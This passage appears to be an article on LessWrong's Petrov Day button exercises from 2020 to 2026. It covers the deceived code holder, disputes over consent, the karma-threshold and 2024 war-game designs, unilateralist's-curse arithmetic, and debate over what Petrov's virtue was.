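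When the message arrived, he had not yet decided whether to use the code. He was waiting until more people were awake, because it would be dull for them to find the site already down. The false message made it seem that holding back would destroy the page. Several commenters thought this brought the exercise closer to Petrov's situation, in which a system he was supposed to trust gave him false information and he had little time to decide.

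It also made the exercise more like the unilateralist's curse. Leong believed he was protecting something that everyone valued, and his mistake alone was enough to take the page down for thousands of people. However, somebody had planted the mistaken belief, whereas the errors of judgement in the model are random.

### A ritual or a game

Pace's main lesson was that he had chosen people for their good intentions without considering whether they could be fooled. Holders also needed to be so hard to trick that nobody would think it worth trying. He had also missed a warning sign. Leong was one of the seven users with some karma who had submitted made-up codes in 2019. Leong didn't remember doing it and asked what message had appeared beside the button that year. Pace answered that there had been none. He concluded that Leong had probably been the most likely of the holders to press the button,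 and that without him the page might well have stayed up.

That conclusion looks doubtful. The friend estimated that he had sent the message to only six or eight people before the page went down, and he had meant to send more. Another recipient, who opened it more than six hours late, said it had not occurred to him that the message might be a trick.

Pace also accepted that people had understood the day differently. Leong said he had taken it for a bit of fun. He had played many role-playing games, and he read the talk of trust and honour as scene-setting that nobody meant literally. An email to 270 people did not feel like a personal request, and with so many codes out, he assumed the page would almost certainly go down. He also pointed out that he had never agreed to take part. Habryka answered that he wouldn't call it "just a game". He cared about whether people could coordinate to keep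 the site up, and he was disappointed.

Other code holders had been as unsure as Leong. Neel Nanda considered pressing the button for entertainment until he read the previous year's comments and saw how seriously people took the exercise. One of the site's administrators admitted that in 2019, when people were talking about selling codes, he had thought of $10,000 as his price. He said Habryka then had to explain to him why the exercise was worth more.

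Pace replied that he had been playful but had never suggested that pressing was acceptable, and that most recipients understood. A commenter who worked with safety-critical parts, such as brakes, objected using the same reasoning that lies behind the curse. He argued that when one failure is enough, the message has to work for the person most likely to misread it, however well the typical reader understands it.

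They also disagreed about the damage. Pace guessed that the front page's 2,000 to 3,000 daily visitors would together have paid about $3,000 to avoid the outage. Leong found the estimate reasonable, but said he had assumed that the organisers would risk the page only if they thought the harm would be trivial. One heavy user of the site would not have paid a dollar to get it back a few hours sooner, and GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong, kept working throughout. Pace and Habryka felt that the main loss was trust, but how much trust a person thinks was lost depends on whether they saw the exercise as a promise or a game.

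### How risky were 270 codes?

Pace had put the chance of the page going down at 40% in 2019 and 20% in 2020. As an illustration, which is not Pace's own calculation, if all holders were equally likely to take the page down and acted independently, a 40% chance with 125 holders would imply a risk of about 0.4% for each. At that rate, the chance with 270 holders in 2020 would be about 67%, compared with Pace's forecast of 20%.

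For the overall risk of a launch to be 20% with 270 code holders, the risk for each holder would have to fall to about 0.08%, a fifth of the earlier figure. The absence of a launch in 2019 was only weak evidence for such a large drop. With 125 holders, there would be no launch 60% of the time if each holder's risk were 0.4%, and 90% of the time if it were 0.08%, so the 2019 result favoured the lower figure by only three to two.

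The holders' risks are no longer independent if someone tries to deceive them, because one message can raise the risk for many of them at once. Suppose a false message reaches eight people, and each has a 30% chance of believing it and entering a code. The chance that at least one does so is 94%, however trustworthy they are otherwise. The risk for the year then depends mostly on whether anyone sends such a message. If the chance of that is 10%, false messages take the page down in about 9% of years. Someone who knew only that each holder's average risk was 3%, and assumed the risks were independent, would have calculated 22%. So the formula can overstate the danger in advance and badly understate it once an attack has begun.

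For the following year, Pace planned to find people to test the system by attacking it, and perhaps to make holders confirm, before they received a code, that they knew LessWrong's staff would never ask them to enter it.

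## Later versions of the exercise and the dispute over its meaning, 2021 to 2026

Ruby, another member of LessWrong's team, took over the exercise from Pace in 2021 and invited the EA Forum to join. LessWrong had previously threatened only its own front page, which was not much like a standoff between two powers. This time, each forum gave 100 of its users personal codes that would take down the other forum's home page for the rest of the day. If one site went down, its code holders had an hour to retaliate. At least one code holder publicly promised to do so, but if people kept such promises, a single prankster could bring down both sites.

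Nobody took down either site, but Ruby's *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) still counted the year as a failure because he had not found 200 people who wanted to take part. Many recipients may not have known they were taking part. According to the mailing software, 70 of the EA Forum's 100 recipients opened the email but only 30 of LessWrong's did, perhaps because spam filters caught the rest. The true numbers may be higher, since such software can miss readers who block images.

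### Complaints about consent

Nobody had asked the code holders whether they wanted codes. Ignoring the email looked the same as supporting the exercise, and the obvious way to object was to press the button, which would inconvenience thousands of people and get the objector publicly blamed. One EA Forum user who had treated the exercise as a game received private warnings that she could lose real opportunities if she pressed the button.

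Aaron Gertler, who ran the Forum's side, apologised in his own *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) and called the criticism about consent "unassailable". He had copied most of LessWrong's wording without discussing with his colleagues how seriously they took the day. He did not think anyone should suffer real consequences for pressing the button, and he doubted the Forum would run the exercise again.

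Ruby apologised too. His email could have passed for an invitation to a murder-mystery party if the reader didn't know the history, and he said that if such a reader had pressed the button, it would have been his fault. He also admitted that he hadn't reread the comments from 2020, which had raised many of the same problems. He accepted that the organisers had been deciding for everyone which symbolic acts counted as good or bad. One commenter thought he was conceding too much, arguing that people can easily leave a forum and that its moderators should be free to shape it boldly.

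Participants' fear for their reputations also made the result harder to interpret. In the EA Forum thread *How would you run the Petrov Day game*, one participant said that holding back under these conditions did not feel like a demonstration of trustworthiness, but still thought the organisers had done something difficult in finding 100 people, none of whom would misread the email, fall for a trick or press the button for fun. A commenter on Ruby's retrospective was less impressed, arguing that a site with 10,000 users may only need to identify the 1% least likely to press, and that some of those may simply be the most susceptible to social pressure.

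People also still disagreed about the cost of an outage. Ruby put the site's value at no less than $2,700 a day, based on what it would cost to run at market salaries. A commenter started from a much more generous $10 million a year, or nearly $30,000 a day, but cut that by 90% because people could read the site on another day, and by another 90% because only the front page would go down, which left about $300. The commenter added that if $30,000 had been at stake, the exercise would have been a terrible idea unless it created at least $10,000 of value, since one year in three had ended in a launch. Ruby replied that a good ritual ought to create that much anyway, to justify the one or two weeks of work that went into it.

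### 2022: anonymity and a falling threshold

Ruby's design for 2022 addressed most of these complaints. Users could opt out beforehand, and 35 did. LessWrong promised not to identify anyone who launched. Instead of choosing code holders, it published one code that worked for any established account with enough karma. The threshold started at 2,300 and fell by 100 an hour, so more and more people could take down the front page. The organisers were fairly sure somebody would, and wanted to see how long it took.

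A bug allowed the first launch, which took down the page after 2 hours and 55 minutes. Ruby (2022), in *Petrov Day Retrospective*, explained that he had written the code in a hurry before leaving for a conference. The program checked whether a user's karma was below the threshold, but accounts with exactly zero karma had no karma entry to check, so they passed. Habryka found the mistake after becoming suspicious that the page had gone down so early. A database check that preserved anonymity confirmed that the launch had come from a zero-karma account. The team restored the page and continued the exercise. The next morning, Ruby accidentally took down the entire site for a while with an untested fix to the opt-out box. Somebody launched again at 5:33 that afternoon, when the threshold was 200 and less than two and a half hours remained.

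Ruby found this encouraging. LessWrong had 1,178 users with more than 300 karma, 335 of them had been active that day, and the page had stayed up until users with less karma could launch. He concluded, partly in jest, that someone who earns that much karma becomes the kind of person who doesn't destroy the world. He conceded that a user with more karma might have waited for the threshold to fall to be harder to identify.

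Martin Randall, a LessWrong user, argued that this possibility ruined the inference. Waiting would divert suspicion and do less harm, because the page would be down for less time. The user counts support his argument. By the end, 1,504 users could launch, and 78% of them had more than 300 karma, so a launcher picked at random would probably have been one of the people Ruby was praising. Ruby's conclusion holds only if people who wanted to press the button did so soon after they became able to.

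The more established users had other reasons to hold off. A European with 300 karma would have had to get up in the middle of the night to launch as soon as it was possible. One commenter and a friend had firmly intended to press the button, but the first outage spoiled the fun and they went to bed.

Even if nobody waited, the sample was too small to show much. Only 271 of the 1,178 users above 300 karma loaded the front page. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of launching, there would be about a 25% chance that none of them launched, so the result is compatible with a risk of that size. At the same risk per person, at least one of the 1,178 would almost certainly launch.

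The number of people able to launch rose from 200 in 2021 to 1,504 in 2022, which would make a launch likelier even if nobody's character or incentives had changed. Comparing the two years therefore does not establish that only the fear of exposure had kept people honest. Some users also had a kind of money at stake on Manifold, a prediction market, where one bettor held shares that would pay the equivalent of $260 if the page went down. Randall looked through the bets afterwards and estimated a 10% chance that they had significantly changed anyone's behaviour.

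### 2023: a poll and a link

The 2023 exercise had no red button, because the next real dilemma probably won't involve one. In response to criticism that they had been deciding on their own what Petrov Day meant, LessWrong's staff sent a private message to everyone who had been active in the previous 24 hours, asking which of four virtues was the day's most important.

Ruby reported the results in *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023). Of 252 people, 57% chose avoiding actions that noticeably increase the chance of civilisation being destroyed, 22% chose resisting social pressure, 11% chose accurately reporting what one believes, and 10% chose quickly getting one's bearings in a new situation. The options were not neutral, since avoiding destruction came first and had the longest description. People who disliked the question could not register a refusal. One critic observed that picking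 "resisting social pressure" from someone else's list involves little resistance.

Voters then received a second message telling them their choice was in the minority. LessWrong planned to build the next year's event around the most popular virtue, but the first person from a minority group to click a link could replace it with their own. Of the 181 people who got this message, 31 clicked.

This came closer to the unilateralist's curse than the buttons had, because people honestly disagreed about what was best for the group. Only 17% clicked, but at that rate a group of ten would contain at least one clicker 85% of the time.

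The second message was false for most recipients. The team had sent the same text to the majority because that was quicker than writing an exception, and 17 of the 31 people who clicked had already voted for the winning virtue. Several people clicked before they understood the choice. The first did so within two minutes, in a panic about running out of time, then felt terrible on realising that they would much rather have seen what the community chose together. Vanessa Kosoy clicked because the message seemed to describe a race. She defended snap judgement when there is no time for anything else, but said she should have re-examined her decision properly afterwards, because she still misread the message on a second look.

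A user called Max H reasoned that a neglected virtue might benefit more from a day of its own, and that the poll had probably produced no majority, so he would only be replacing one minority's choice with another's. His argument was sensible, but it relied on a wrong guess about what the others wanted, which the false message had made more plausible.

### 2024: generals and Petrovs

Kosoy pointed out that LessWrong had promised the choice to the first clicker from a real minority, so accurate reporting had won. The team kept to that wording. According to *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold, 2024), they then invited the first person who had clicked the link to a surprise meeting and gave them an hour to design the next game.

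The staff reworked the result in about two days. More than 300 users opted in, which dealt with the complaint about consent, and only they could lose access to the front page. Ten volunteers became generals, five each for East Wrong and West Wrong, and any general could launch an attack alone. One more volunteer on each side played Petrov. Each Petrov's sensors always showed some incoming missiles, usually more during a real attack, and every hour he had to tell his generals either that all was clear or that missiles were on the way.

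Earlier critics had complained that nobody had a reason to press the button except mischief. *[Completed] The 2024 Petrov Day Scenario* (2024) therefore offered the generals karma for winning a war:

| Outcome | Each general | Each ordinary participant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | +100 | 0 |
| One side attacks | +1,000 for the attackers, −300 for the victims | +25 for the attackers, −50 for the victims |
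| Both sides attack | −300 | −50, and no front page for 48 hours |

A commenter noticed that the generals could expect more karma than peace would give them if the two sides tossed a coin, let the winner attack and agreed not to retaliate. Each general would gain 350 karma on average, while ordinary participants would lose 12.5. Another user called on citizens to counter this incentive by downvoting the posts of any general who got them attacked. The moderators replied that mass downvoting was against the rules, which led to some teasing about a government that rewards nuclear war and forbids protest.

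No general attacked. Early in the afternoon, the generals promised one another, in a channel everyone could read, to disclose any launch. This more or less ended the game. The Petrovs reported all clear every hour and earned 1,000 karma each.

The exercise came closer to a false alarm than this suggests. A Petrov gained 200 karma for a correct report and lost 300 for a wrong one, so reporting an attack made sense only if he thought it more likely than not. But in the opening hours one Petrov, Stephen Fowler, did not know whether a general could launch without teammates finding out. While a bug had the site offline, he asked a moderator to report incoming missiles if the sensor reading was above a certain number. Arnold and Pace later calculated that this instruction had about a 40% chance of producing a false warning. They had decided to skip that hour's report because of the outage, without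 knowing about his message. Once the generals had made their promises, Fowler stopped relying on the sensors.

### 2025 and 2026: back to candles

By 2025 the game was hard to outdo, and people were still complaining that they couldn't tell whether it was a game or a ritual. In *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony*, Arnold wrote that he had suggested dropping the button and encouraging people to celebrate instead. The front page carried an animated version of Babcock's candlelit ceremony for readers with no local group. Nine days earlier, in *Meetup Month*, Arnold had urged readers to hold the ceremony at home, writing under his username, Raemon (2025). He later thought this hadn't worked especially well, partly because it competed with other meetups.

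A commenter who was teaching an AI safety course that day had run a war game for the students, with two teams and false alarms. One team attacked, and the other did not retaliate.

There is no record of an exercise on either site in September 2026. LessWrong's index of Petrov Day posts lists site events only up to 2024, but it may be incomplete because it omits the 2025 ceremony. It does include a new booklet for the home ceremony, which a user posted on 1 September 2026. The EA Forum's index lists the 2021 exercise and a 2024 essay on Petrov's virtues, but no second exercise.

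### Was Petrov a unilateralist?

The most persistent objection to the button was that it taught the wrong lesson. One commenter on Ruby's 2021 retrospective argued that people admire Petrov because he defied social pressure and risked his career, whereas the exercise showed that LessWrong's users conform under the same threats. Another pointed out that Petrov had been under pressure to pass on the alarm, while the personal codes and the promise to name whoever used one put all the pressure on code holders to leave the button alone.

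Ruby answered that what mattered most was not pressing the button, whatever the incentives. The first critic replied that this put Petrov in the same category as Stalin, Mao and every other leader who had nuclear weapons and never started a nuclear war, whereas Petrov stood out for judging well when he was unsure and when the wrong people would be angry with him. Ruby was happy to honour leaders who had refused to escalate, for instance in the Cuban missile crisis. Adding them to the holiday doesn't meet the objection, because they too had faced pressure towards war.

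A better reply is that Petrov acted alone in following his own judgement over his side's procedures, but he did not impose a dangerous action on the rest of the world. Ruby's rule was that people should use their own judgement to avoid destruction but should not rely on it alone to cause destruction.

The arithmetic of the curse supports this distinction. Suppose four people each have an even chance of misjudging a false alarm. If all four must believe the alarm before anyone launches, they launch by mistake about 6% of the time. If each has a separate button, at least one launches 94% of the time. Petrov was one link in a chain of command, where a person with doubts makes a mistaken launch less likely, while each additional LessWrong code holder made one more likely because each had a button. It is therefore consistent to speak up in Petrov's position and hold back in a code holder's.

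Ruby's rule is less useful when people can't tell which option is destructive. Leong entered his code in 2020 because he believed it would save the page. Arnold has come to think that one of Petrov's most important virtues was his ability to work out quickly what was going on, and Leong's mistake is a good argument for that view.

Much of the dispute also rested on the assumption that Petrov had refused to do his duty. Ruby wrote that Petrov chose not to relay the alarm. By Podvig's account, though, Petrov's job was to send his superiors an assessment, and he sent one, even if overruling the computer may have broken protocol. So some commenters on the 2021 and 2023 retrospectives had good grounds for saying that he was doing his job and would have reported an attack if he had believed one was happening.

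They concluded that Petrov's real virtue was honest reporting, which only 11% had chosen in the poll. Honest reporting fits better than open rebellion, but not perfectly. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, and an officer who cared only about accuracy would have told headquarters that he couldn't tell, but Petrov reported a malfunction. In an interview quoted in the 2024 announcement, he recalled deciding not to take responsibility for starting a third world war. Pace has since settled on responsibility as the virtue of the day, meaning that people should examine for themselves what their actions will do, even when nobody has asked them to. Of all the candidates, this comes closest to describing Petrov, who had to give a definite answer without being sure of it.

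The objection to the button still stands, even if Petrov was less of a rebel than the critics believed. From 2019 to 2021, a person who had thought carefully about the harm and a person who was afraid of being named would both have left the page alone. One commenter suggested paying $500 to the first person to launch and giving $2,000 to a good cause if nobody did, so that people would gain personally by pressing. LessWrong never tried this with the front page, though the karma rewards of 2024 followed a similar idea. Another user defended the social pressure, pointing out that conscientious objectors have often come from religious communities with strict norms. People who grow up with a norm against destruction may find it easier to refuse an order elsewhere, but that depends on their having accepted the reasons for the norm, and leaving the button alone doesn't show that they have.
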